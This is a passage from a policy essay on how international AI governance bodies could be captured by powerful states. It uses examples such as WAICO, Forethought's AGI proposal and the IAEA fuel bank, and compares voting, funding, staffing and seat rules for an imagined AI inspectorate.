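The Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York. In 2027 it meets in New York, where delegates will need American visas. Visa refusals could prevent some delegates from questioning the panel's findings in person, though the findings themselves would not change.

### Britain's report and the network of institutes

The International AI Safety Report depends almost entirely on the British government. Britain announced the report at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a prominent Canadian AI researcher, to chair it. Britain's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. An advisory panel of nominees from 30 countries comments on the drafts, but the UK government says the panel's role is to advise the chair, so other countries cannot outvote him.

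This arrangement is quick. Britain published an interim report within about six months of the summit, while the UN took nearly a year to agree on rules for its panel after deciding to set one up. The arrangement also lets Britain end the report by declining to pay for another edition, without a vote by the other 29 countries. Britain has less reason to bias the report than the United States or China would, since it has fewer leading AI developers to protect, but it does have some, and it wants investment from American AI companies.

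Bengio is also one of the two elected co-chairs of the UN panel. Having one person lead both assessments saves work and prevents needless contradictions between them. But it also weakens a useful check, because readers of two independent assessments would notice if pressure on one had softened its conclusions. It would help if the two bodies avoided sharing other senior people or donors.

The network of institutes has no independent staff to capture. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists its members as Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

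Each institute's staff openly work for their own government, which is proper in a forum for comparing test methods. It would become a problem if the network grew into an inspectorate and kept the same people. Its inspectors would then all be on loan from governments, as UNSCOM's were in Iraq, and most would come from American allies.

### The organization in Shanghai

WAICO is the only one of the four that is a full international organization with a treaty, dues and a permanent seat. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more had joined by August, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Neither the United States nor any European Union member had signed.

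Xi Jinping called WAICO's creation "a major move by China", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended and endorsed it as a "natural development" of an earlier Xi initiative. But WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), so Article 100 of the UN Charter does not protect its staff from their governments' instructions.

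According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the agreement gives China no special voting rights. The Council, which includes all members, tries to reach consensus. If it can't, it decides by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. At least two thirds of all members must attend. The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it, so very few states could make the first decisions. The table assumes minimum attendance and no abstentions.

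| States that have ratified | Attendance needed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 |

Magliveras gives 13 votes for 29 members, but that is slightly less than two thirds of 20. With three members, a single vote would be enough if the only other state present abstained. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then amount to a bilateral arrangement. The danger is greatest at the start, because the Council still has to adopt the financial regulations and, presumably, its own rules of procedure. SESEC reports that WAICO was also still settling its leadership in August 2026. A handful of states may therefore choose the rules and leaders before others ratify.

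Members' dues will follow the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, where the highest class pays 50 times as much as the lowest ordinary class. If China took the highest class and the other 28 founders each paid a tenth as much on average, China would owe 26 percent of the dues. That is a large share, but the United States has paid about as much in other organizations without controlling them.

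The other sources of money are more worrying. WAICO may accept contributions from companies, individuals and outside governments if the Council approves and the money does not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" its purposes. The Council would therefore be judging money that it wants to receive. WAICO can also earn revenue from cooperative projects, and one of its functions is to match suppliers of AI with members that need it. Xinhua counts more than 6,200 AI companies in China, while SESEC describes most other members' technical capabilities as limited. If WAICO took a fee for each match, most of that income would come from sales of Chinese products.

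China will be WAICO's founder and host, probably its largest funder, and the home of most of its suppliers. It has also promised to train people from developing countries, according to the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS). CEIAS analyst Veronika Blablová noted that little was known about WAICO's funding. An article on the Hungarian university site Ludovika observes that WAICO's statements do not mention human rights, and that Serbia, one of its few European members, has received substantial Chinese investment.

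WAICO has made too few decisions for any of this to count as capture yet. Many members may sensibly have decided that cheap technology and training are worth some Chinese influence. The agreement commits WAICO to an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory" environment for developing AI, and outsiders can check whether it keeps that commitment. If WAICO treats Brazilian or Indonesian suppliers the same as Chinese ones in its matching service and technical standards, the fears were probably exaggerated. If it repeatedly favours Chinese companies for reasons its staff cannot defend, it will be moving toward capture.

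### Proposals for a stronger body

Belfield wants to build an International AI Agency from the network of institutes and the AI summits. National regulators would first require developers to report large training runs, assess their risks and share the results of safety tests. The agency would harmonize these rules and monitor whether states enforce them. Trial audits and inspections of data centres come last in his plan.

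Until then, the agency would presumably have to judge each state largely on evidence from that state's own regulator. The states with the most AI companies would supply most of the evidence and employ most of the people qualified to evaluate it. Starting inspections earlier, even on a small scale, would give the agency some information that no government had filtered.

Under Belfield's plan, only states that complied with the agency's rules could import the most advanced chips. He points out that some steps in making them involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the comparable nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. That makes the ban easier to enforce, but it gives the few states where those companies operate great power over the agency. If the agency found an American ally in breach, the United States could keep selling chips to that ally. It could also refuse to supply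 a rival that the agency had approved. The agency would need a binding promise from the exporting states to follow its findings in both cases, and some way to penalize states that broke it.

Belfield proposes that a partnership of companies and allied governments, led by the United States, build advanced AI. He thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. The rules would provide for American leadership, so the ordinary use of that leadership would not count as capture. But agreements with adversaries come in the last phase, after the partnership has absorbed the remaining projects. By then the founders would have decided where the computers were, who ran them and how members voted, and a latecomer such as China would have little reason to trust those arrangements.

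In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft agreement for a coalition that would restrict large training runs. The United States and China would lead it jointly from the start. Neither would trust the other to run the verification alone, so each would have good reason to expose favouritism toward the other. Smaller members would have less protection whenever the two agreed, for instance to be lenient with both countries' developers.

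Much of this work leaves voting rules open. *International AI Institutions*, the review of forty-nine proposals, asks whether such a body should decide by consensus or simple majority and leaves the answer to later research. If all 30 members of an inspectorate had to agree before it could declare a violation, the accused state could block the finding by itself. Under simple majority, it would need 14 allies to force a tie. A state that sells chips or gives aid to most of the other members could probably find them.

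The review also cites Bak-Coleman and others, who warn that research on digital technologies often faces restrictions on data. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission, but an AI body can study an unreleased model only if its developer grants access or a government compels it to. A company could therefore influence the body's findings by choosing which models to show it, without funding the body or hiring any of its staff.

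## Why would a body entrusted with the exit be harder to protect?

Powerful governments can do an AI body more harm than a developer that hides its models, and they have most reason to interfere when the stakes are high. That leads to a gloomy argument about any body entrusted with the exit from the period of catastrophic AI risk:

1. A leading state overrides an organization's rules when its interests are intense enough.
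2. A body entrusted with the exit would touch such interests nearly all the time.
3. Leading states would therefore override its rules nearly all the time.

In Stone's model, weaker states put up with an occasional override because they get extra say in ordinary times. Without ordinary times, they would get nothing in return. Suppose a small member gains 1 from each decision that follows the rules and loses 3 from each override. With 5 overrides in every 100 decisions, the member is ahead by 80. With 25 it breaks even. With 40 it is 60 behind and should withdraw, and if it stays because it has nowhere else to go, the body is captured.

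### Do intense interests always win?

Leading states tend to override rules when they care enough, sometimes without capturing the technical body involved. In 2003 the United States went to war in Iraq despite UNMOVIC's findings, without getting the inspectors to change them. Similarly, if an AI inspectorate found a training run unsafe, the developer's government could let the run go ahead anyway.

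A leading state usually shows restraint because it will need the organization again. If an organization is worth $10 billion a year to a state that expects to use it for 20 years, wrecking it would cost the state about $200 billion, which few disputes could justify. If the state instead expects AI to settle the contest between the great powers within two years, wrecking the organization would cost it only $20 billion.

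Much therefore depends on what governments believe about AI. A government that expects AI to matter about as much as electricity has reason to protect its reputation, but one that expects a short lead to be decisive has much less. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered both views in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and thought American leaders were more likely to hold the first.

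### How often would the stakes be high?

An episode in June 2026 suggests that a government can be easily alarmed. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The order even covered the company's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, including businesses and government users in allied countries.

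The reported trigger was that someone had bypassed the models' safety guardrails, which exposed the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. People often bypass such guardrails, so a body overseeing many models would regularly face similar alarms.

The department withdrew the emergency order after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026), which fits Stone's picture of a brief override followed by a return to normal. But an executive order in the same month created a standing process for the government to review the most advanced models before release, so what had been an emergency power was becoming routine.

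Much of an inspectorate's work would still be routine, such as counting chips and checking logs, and a government that fears its rivals' AI wants those counts to be accurate. A body that builds the most advanced systems has no such routine work, because each decision about what to train, when to release it or who may use it could shift the military balance. The argument from constant high stakes is therefore strong for a body that builds AI but much weaker for one that only inspects.

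### Would rival powers block one another?

The most common reply is that an AI body would have two leading states, and each would want to stop the other from bending the rules. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI. If important decisions required both governments' agreement, neither could easily skew them in its own favor.

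This only works if both the United States and China are members. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. Forethought would encourage China to join its proposed project, but not as a founder, because it presumes the United States would refuse. Without China, the project would have no single member able to stand up to the United States.

The effects of a deadlock also depend on what developers may do while it lasts. If they may train whatever they like until the body objects, a deadlock helps whoever is ahead. If they need approval before starting a large run, it stops everyone, which is safer but could also hold up urgent defensive work. A veto also cannot stop a host state's soldiers from entering a data centre.

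### The plan of 1946

A body that holds advanced chips, a research site or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) has more that is worth seizing than an inspectorate that owns only cameras and notebooks.

American planners, including the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, faced this problem after the Second World War. They did not believe that inspectors could police dangerous plants that stayed in national hands. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. Countries could run safer operations, such as small research reactors, under licence.

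America's main atomic sites (Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos) were all on its own soil, so other countries had to trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. An international guard would not have helped much, since against the host's army it could be "little more than a token". The planners wanted the Authority's charter to spread plants and stockpiles among countries instead. A host that seized those on its territory would gain no decisive lead, because the other countries would have similar ones on theirs. The seizure would also warn everyone that the host was preparing for war.

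To gain time, the Authority would also keep stockpiles small, treat the material to make it unsuitable for bombs, and design its plants to minimize danger.

The plan relied on deterrence, which had a serious flaw. The obvious response to one seizure was another seizure, after which several countries would be racing to build bombs with the Authority's plants. The balance would also have taken years to create. Until then the United States would have kept most of its stockpiles, plants and experience, and would have been far ahead if the scheme had collapsed. The plan was never tested, because the Soviet Union rejected a version that the American negotiator Bernard Baruch had amended.

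A US State Department planning paper from the 1950s considered a smaller pool of uranium under the UN. It argued that countries would depend less on the pool's safeguards if they kept much larger stockpiles of their own, but that a large transfer would make the pool's security a far more serious concern. The same reasoning applies to AI. Giving one body a monopoly on the most advanced systems might end the race to build them, but it would leave the other members with nothing comparable if the host took over.

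### Intelsat's handover

Another approach is to let the leading state run a project at first but commit it to giving up control later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how this happened at Intelsat, an organization that built a worldwide network of communications satellites.

The United States led in this technology and wanted a quick success in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. COMSAT, a private company set up under American law, managed the system. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent, which required some European support. For some of these, such as budgets and contracts, the extra requirement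 fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days, which Canada, Japan and Australia could supply together. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. Members then negotiated the permanent agreements they had promised, which took effect in 1973. The agreements capped the American vote at 40 percent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat, with a transition that lasted until 1979.

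The United States kept its promise on Intelsat partly because everyone had expected its technical lead to shrink. It had traded later influence for a fast start on its own terms. Forethought accepts that the United States might be less willing to make that trade if its lead in AI were growing. We can also learn little about seizure from Intelsat, because its satellites were in orbit and its members could own the ground stations on their territory.

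Forethought's 2026 proposal is for an international body to build "AGI", meaning AI that can do essentially any economically useful human task more cheaply than people can. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

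The proposal's voting shares have a flaw that could give the United States just over two thirds of the votes. The proposal sets aside 23 percent of the shares for later buyers, including companies, which would get no votes. If only shares with votes count, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 percent, until other countries bought some of that block. The only check on it would then be the founders' separate consent, a condition that the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits.

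The date of the handover is a bigger problem. Under the draft, permanent arrangements are due within five years after AGI is developed, or by 2045 if that is sooner. Intelsat's members renegotiated while the American lead was shrinking. The members of an AI project might have to renegotiate just after the United States had gained the largest lead in its history, with half of the project's computers on its soil. They would be wiser to insist on a handover before the United States gains that lead.

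### A uranium reserve in Kazakhstan

The IAEA already keeps dangerous property on one state's territory. It owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the basic ingredient of reactor fuel, in the Kazakh city of Oskemen. A country that can't buy fuel elsewhere can apply to the IAEA for some. The reserve holds 90 tonnes, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023). NS Energy reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American non-profit), the European Union and several governments gave $150 million to set up the reserve and run it for ten years.

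The host agreement in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) bars Kazakhstan from searching, requisitioning or confiscating the agency's property by executive, judicial or legislative action. Kazakhstan pays for electricity and staff and charges the agency one euro a year for storage. Its police guard the site, but the agency can fit its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment, so it should at least learn of a seizure quickly.

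The agreement also closes the gap that let the United States avoid arbitration over the Palestinian mission. If Kazakhstan failed to name an arbitrator, the president of the International Court of Justice could name one after six months. Kazakhstan would have to pay for moving the reserve abroad if its breach of the agreement forced the move. The first ten-year term ends in January 2027, and the agreement then renews automatically unless one side has given a year's notice.

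These are good terms, but there is also little to gain from seizing the reserve. Its uranium is enriched to less than 5 percent, far below what a bomb needs, and the host had to be a country without nuclear weapons, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement*. A more dangerous stockpile would be a harder test of such terms. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reports that Kazakhstan has been mentioned as a possible custodian of Iran's uranium under a deal with Washington.

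### Weights can be copied

Copying model weights is harder to detect than taking uranium because the originals stay where they were, so the other members may never find out if the host does it. At one byte each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, would fit on a portable drive.

This removes both protections in the 1946 plan. Copying the weights secretly would give no warning, and keeping a full set in each of five countries would give spies five places to steal them from. Spreading the weights this way would stop one host from denying the model to the others, but it wouldn't stop any host from misusing it.

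Chips are much more like reactors. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A host can't secretly move a cluster of that size, and the other members would notice if the host locked their staff out.

However, a host may not need soldiers. In June 2026 the American government made two models unavailable worldwide by sending a letter. An AI body would need immunity as broad as the IAEA has in Kazakhstan. Even that might not protect it if, as Forethought proposes, a private company in the host state ran its models.

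The power to cut others off can lead them to build their own alternatives, even if it is never used. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signals in a crisis, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Members who feared that an AI body's host might cut them off would have reason to keep national projects going, and so to continue the race that the body was supposed to end.

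### Locks that need several governments

One technical answer is to make chips or weights useless unless several governments agree. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips that would start a job only after every party had signed it cryptographically. It compares them with nuclear weapon locks that require more than one authorized person, but treats the idea as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases.

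*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that might do this. A tamper-proof case would hold the chip and a second processor that enforces agreed rules, such as letting only certain devices decrypt a model. Forethought proposes encrypting its project's weights and dividing them among the nine founders, so that nobody could use them unless six agreed. It would also give every founder's leaders access to switches that shut down the data centres.

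Requiring more governments to agree protects each of them better but blocks more reasonable requests. Suppose three governments hold the pieces of a key, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing a reasonable request. If all three must agree, 27 percent of reasonable requests fail. If two are enough, only about 3 percent fail, but two allies can then use the model against the third. A shutdown switch that any single government could use would let each of them threaten to stop the whole project.

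The host also has physical possession of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a physical attack could probably extract a chip's secret key unless the chip was substantially hardened. It also suggests dividing a model between two data centres, so that neither has all the weights and every answer needs both. That would protect the model better against a single host, as long as no complete copy existed elsewhere. Once an unprotected copy has leaked, withdrawing consent cannot stop its use. As of April 2026, nobody had implemented a detailed design for approval by several governments, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

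### Three hosts

Suppose a body owns 300,000 advanced chips and plans a training run that needs all of them for four months, or 1.2 million chip-months. Country A seizes the chips on its territory and starts the run alone. Countries B and C pool all the chips they have and start the same run. The table assumes that twice as many chips finish in half the time, which overstates how fast B and C would be because their sites are far apart.

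| Where the chips are | Chips A can use | A finishes in | Chips B and C can use | B and C finish in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third in each country | 100,000 | 12 months | 200,000 | 6 months |
| Half in A, a quarter each in B and C | 150,000 | 8 months | 150,000 | 8 months |
| A third in each, plus private chips: 400,000 in A, 50,000 each in B and C | 500,000 | 2.4 months | 300,000 | 4 months |

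The plan of 1946 works if countries A, B and C each hold a third of the body's chips and there are no others. A then falls behind, provided that B and C trust each other enough to work together. If they work separately, all three countries need 12 months. Putting half the chips in one country, as Forethought would, removes the other countries' combined advantage. Private chips can reverse that advantage, so dividing the body's own chips equally offers little protection unless the body owns most of the world's chips or can control the rest.

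Knowledge matters as much as hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If A had kept one such halving secret, it would finish in 6 months even if each host held a third of the chips, as fast as B and C together. The three hosts would therefore need to share their methods as well as their chips.

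All these figures apply only if A still has to train the model. If A already had a usable copy of the finished weights, it could start running the model the same day, and B and C would not have months to respond.

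## Which rules would keep an AI body from being captured?

Written rules cannot stop a host from copying model weights, but they can do a good deal to protect a body that only inspects. The example used here is an imagined inspectorate with 40 member states, headquarters in one of them and a budget of $300 million a year. It has 300 technical staff, including 120 inspectors who work in teams of six. Each member has one vote in the assembly, and a board of 15 states supervises the work between assembly meetings. The table gives two possible rulebooks for this body, with illustrative figures.

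| Matter | Weak rules | Strong rules |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | One office | A second working office in another country; neither host is among the five largest payers |
| Dues | In proportion to national income, so the largest member pays 30% | The same, but nobody pays more than 15% |
| Reserve | One month's costs ($25 million) | Six months' costs ($150 million) |
| Loaned staff | No limit | At most 10% of technical staff and 2% from any one state, with none on inspections |
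| Head | Four years, renewable; a majority of votes cast can dismiss | One term of seven years; dismissal only for cause, after a tribunal agrees |
| Findings | The board approves or rejects them without giving reasons | The inspectorate publishes them with reasons, and they stand unless a double majority overturns them |

### The host refuses visas

Suppose the host has a dispute with three other members and stops issuing visas to their citizens, including 40 of the inspectors. Under the weak rules, these inspectors cannot reach the only office, and the number of teams falls from 20 to 13. The inspectorate could move, but that would take three years on the timetable in WHO's agreement with Egypt.

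Under the strong rules, the 40 work from the second office, which already has secure rooms and copies of the records. The seat can move there too if necessary. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the treaty behind the particle physics centre in Geneva, lets two thirds of all members move the seat to the site of another CERN laboratory. Under the same rule, moving the inspectorate's seat would take 27 votes, and the host could not block the move alone. If the second office cost $20 million a year, it would use about 7 percent of the budget.

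A second office does not help the inspectorate inspect the host itself, because the host still controls its own border. Even CERN's members, who have little to fear from each other's physicists, did not let the treaty override their national laws on entry. The rules can at most attach a consequence to a refusal. If a state turns away an inspector, the inspectorate offers one of another nationality within a week. If the state turns that one away too, the inspectorate reports that the state has refused inspection.

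### The largest payer stops paying

A ceiling on dues seems to favour the richest member. The UN General Assembly has set a maximum of 22 percent for 2025 to 2027, and the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Regular Budget Contributions* says this benefits the United States. The European Union complained in 1997, according to United Nations records, that the ceiling was a significant exception to the principle that members pay what they can afford.

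But a ceiling also limits how much a body can lose when one member stops paying. In 1985 Olof Palme, then Sweden's prime minister, proposed that no state should pay more than 10 to 12 percent of the UN's core budget. Gautam (2017), a former UN official, recalls in *Responding to US Budget Cuts for United Nations* that the United States opposed this because it feared losing leverage, and that European governments did not want to pay more. Gautam thinks the other members could make up the difference with modest increases. The increases would have to be larger now that China is also a very large payer. The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026) puts US and Chinese dues at $767 million and $635 million, out of a budget of $3.45 billion. Under Palme's ceiling, the other members would have to pay 28 to 35 percent more.

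In the imagined inspectorate, capping the largest payer's share at 15 percent raises the other members' dues by 21 percent, from $210 million to $255 million. But the inspectorate could then keep running for much longer if the largest payer stopped paying. The table shows how long the reserve would cover the gap if nobody else paid more.

| Reserve | Largest payer owes 30% | Largest payer owes 15% |
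|---|---|---|
| One month's costs | 3.3 months | 6.7 months |
| Six months' costs | 20 months | 40 months |

How long an inspectorate's cash lasts matters because penalties for non-payment are slow. A CERN member loses its vote only when it owes more than its dues for the current and previous years combined. Under the weak rules, an inspectorate with that penalty would run out of money long before the non-payer lost its vote. Under the strong rules, it would still have more than a year's cash when that happened.

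The UN had no such cushion in 2026. In July its finance chief expected the cash to run out after August. The United States was about $2 billion in arrears, and China had yet to pay $430 million of that year's dues. The UN had already cut its budget by about 7 percent and abolished some 2,900 posts, but *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) points out that a smaller budget does not solve non-payment. A member that owes 22 percent of the budget and pays nothing still leaves the UN 22 percent short after the cuts.

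One of the UN's own rules made matters worse by requiring it to credit members with unspent money, even when the money was unspent because it had never arrived. The General Assembly suspended this rule on 30 June, but Human Rights Watch warned in *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) that severe problems remained. The United States later planned to pay $725 million (The Jerusalem Post, *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*), which is less than its dues for a single year.

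An inspectorate should therefore keep its unspent money until its reserve is full. Ideally, the founders would fill the reserve before the inspectorate opens, because a 10 percent surcharge on dues would take five years to raise $150 million.

### A third of the technical staff are on loan

A newspaper then discovers that two governments are still paying 100 of the 300 technical staff, who are on loan from them. The weak rules allow this. If the loaned staff are spread evenly among the inspectors, about 92 percent of the teams include at least one of them. The board cannot send them home without losing a third of its experts, and either government could recall its people before the board acts.

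Under the strong rules, two governments can lend no more than 12 people between them, or 4 percent of the technical staff, and none of the 12 may do inspections. The governments could place 100 people on the staff only by deceit, for example if employees drew the inspectorate's salary while secretly keeping a post at home. The rules therefore require staff to declare all their income and any promised jobs each year. The inspectorate can dismiss anyone it catches lying, but it will not catch everyone.

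Employing its own people costs the inspectorate more. If each of the 100 replacements cost $300,000 a year, the bill would be $30 million, a tenth of the budget. A roster of trained outsiders like UNMOVIC's could fill some of the posts while the inspectorate recruited.

### A leading state demands the head's dismissal

The head publishes a finding against a leading state, and that state asks the assembly to dismiss her. The vote is 16 in favour and 8 against, with 16 abstentions. Under the weak rules, this is enough to remove her that afternoon.

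CERN can dismiss a director-general only if two thirds of all its members vote for it. That rule would protect the head of the imagined inspectorate, and it would have kept José Bustani in his post at the chemical weapons inspectorate. But CERN's members don't have to give a reason, so a state that could gather 27 votes in the imagined inspectorate could still have its head dismissed for an honest finding.

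The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, has a different rule. The founding document it put to its members allows its council to remove the head "only for cause" (Global Environment Facility, 2023). This phrase gives little protection if the council decides what counts as a cause. Bustani did get a ruling from an outside tribunal, but it came 15 months after he lost his job. The strong rules therefore require a tribunal to rule before members can vote on dismissal. The tribunal has 60 days to decide whether the evidence shows misconduct or incapacity, and the head stays in office meanwhile unless the judges suspend her. If they find against her, 27 members must still vote to dismiss her.

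A government can instead wait for the head's term to end. The head of the Global Environment Facility (GEF) serves four years and can be reappointed for four more, which gives him a reason to please the council during the first term. Limiting the head to a single term would remove that reason.

The best evidence for single terms comes from the European Court of Human Rights. It has one judge from each member state, who also sits on cases against that state. Judges could seek another term until 2010, when the court moved to single terms. Molbæk-Steensig, in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, found that after the change judges wrote more opinions criticizing the states that had appointed them and fewer defending those states. The head of an inspectorate has more power than one judge among many, so governments would try harder to influence her. A single term also would not remove her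 hopes of a later job at home.

Published reasons help protect the inspectorate because outsiders can compare them. Each finding should name the rule that the state broke, set out the evidence, and explain any difference from earlier cases. Secrets should go in an annex for the board. But governments can use the same reasons to identify officials who ruled against them. Hermansen and Naurin (2022), who studied the EU's Court of Justice, argue that governments look for such information when they decide whether to reappoint a judge. An inspectorate should therefore keep the names of individual inspectors out of its findings. The head can sign them because she cannot be reappointed.

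### Double majorities

Under the weak rules, a finding needs eight of the board's 15 votes, so an accused state on the board needs only seven allies to block it. Under the strong rules, the finding takes effect unless members overturn it by a double majority. The GEF's version requires the support of 60 percent of participating states, which must together account for 60 percent of contributions. Under the same thresholds, an accused state in the inspectorate would need 23 other members to join it, and together they would have to supply 60 percent of the money.

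The same formula works for budgets and general policy. It prevents the big payers from outvoting everyone else and the small ones from spending the big payers' money against their will. However, any seventeen members can block a decision, and so can any group that supplies more than 40 percent of the money. Three members paying the 15 percent maximum would be enough. Without that ceiling, a member that paid 30 percent would need allies who paid just over 10 percent.

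Jakobeit (2004), in *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*, found that the GEF had not taken a formal vote in ten years. Members reached consensus by working out how a vote would have gone, and Jakobeit thinks the double majority gave developing countries more weight in that calculation. This is plausible, but he was writing for the German development ministry, which wanted double majorities at the World Bank too. A grant-making fund also has fewer bitter disputes than an inspectorate. Jakobeit acknowledges that donors kept control of how much they gave, and that some developing countries' representatives lacked the expertise to use their influence.

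An inspectorate that weights votes by contributions should count only the last three years of payments. The GEF counts everything a state has ever paid. Under that rule, a member that paid 15 percent of contributions for ten years and then stopped would still have 10 percent of the weight five years later, if the others covered its share.

The fund that helps developing countries stop using ozone-depleting chemicals divides its members into two groups of seven, one from developed countries and one from developing countries. A contested decision needs two thirds of the votes overall and a majority in each group. An AI treaty might likewise separate the states with leading AI developers from the rest. But if the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

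### Vetoes and the right to leave

States that expect to lose votes often insist on a veto or a right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024), in *Insuring the Weak*, studied organizations created between 1945 and 2005 and found that the more unequal the founders were, the more likely the founding treaty was to contain one of these safeguards. Their summary, *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, reports withdrawal clauses in 41 percent of the bodies that decide unanimously, 57 percent of those with one vote per state, and 77 percent of those with weighted votes. Members seem to need a right to leave less when each of them has a veto.

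An early draft, *Insuring the weak*, models how a legal right to leave protects weaker states. Suppose membership is worth 5 to them, and stronger states can push through policies that make them worse off. If leaving carries no penalty, the stronger states can impose losses of up to 5 before the weaker ones leave. If leaving without a legal right would bring the weaker states penalties and reputational damage worth another 3, the stronger states can impose losses of up to 8. A withdrawal clause may therefore be restraining the stronger states even if no one has ever used it.

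The same safeguards can help powerful states. Daßler and his co-authors argue that declining powers, which can no longer get their way by voting, now use vetoes and withdrawal clauses to extort concessions. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes a case from 2018 in which the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended.

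The imagined inspectorate should give nobody a veto over its findings, because an accused state would use it. Members need a right to leave, but only after long notice. Most organizations require six months to a year. If a dangerous training run takes four months, a state could give six months' notice, start the run once it had left, and finish ten months after its announcement. Two years' notice, with inspections continuing throughout, would give the other members more time to respond.

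Daßler and his co-authors also suggest special penalties for powerful members that leave. A fine would not deter a great power. Forfeiting 15 percent of the inspectorate's reserve, for example, would cost it $22.5 million. Belfield proposes that states that break the rules lose access to advanced chips. That loss would matter much more, except to a state that makes its own.

### Would the leading states accept the strong rules?

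Strongly insulating the inspectorate from state influence may drive away the states it most needs. Suppose a leading state values reliable inspection of its rivals at 10, and its dues and the limits on its own developers at minus 12. If it also expects informal influence worth 4, it has a net gain of 2 and joins. If the rules remove that influence, it has a net loss of 2 and stays out. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2021) make a similar point about expertise, which they call "bounded in equilibrium".

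The record of withdrawals is more reassuring. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, and find no systematic link between an organization's authority and how likely members are to leave. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave, though the other 90 percent include threats that got states what they wanted. The figures also cover only members, and a government that finds the rules too strict may never join.

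About half of the states that leave an organization later return, but this is less reassuring for a body entrusted with the exit, because returning can take years. The United States stayed out of UNESCO for about two decades after its first departure and about five years after its second. Even five years might be the whole period in which the inspectorate was needed. In an earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubted that withdrawals generally kill organizations, but they found that the risk rises when founding members leave. Anyone designing a serious AI inspectorate would want the leading AI states among its founders.

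One way to keep these states is to grant them privileges openly, such as the special vetoes or senior posts that Daßler and his co-authors suggest. A permanent board seat or a deputy's post would do little damage, provided the deputy had no control over findings. A better way is to make membership more valuable, for instance by giving members prompt and detailed inspection reports on their rivals. In the example above, the leading state would join without any informal influence if those reports were worth 13 to it instead of 10.

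### Pressure through the channels left open

A state that cannot influence the inspectorate directly may put pressure on other members instead, as the United States did in the dispute over shipping emissions. *How Negative Institutional Power Moderates Contestation* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck, 2024) concludes from twelve case studies that a dissatisfied power's ability to block decisions affects how it contests an institution. A rule that blocks one form of influence may therefore just lead a state to use another, much as donors seem to replace earmarks with staff posts.

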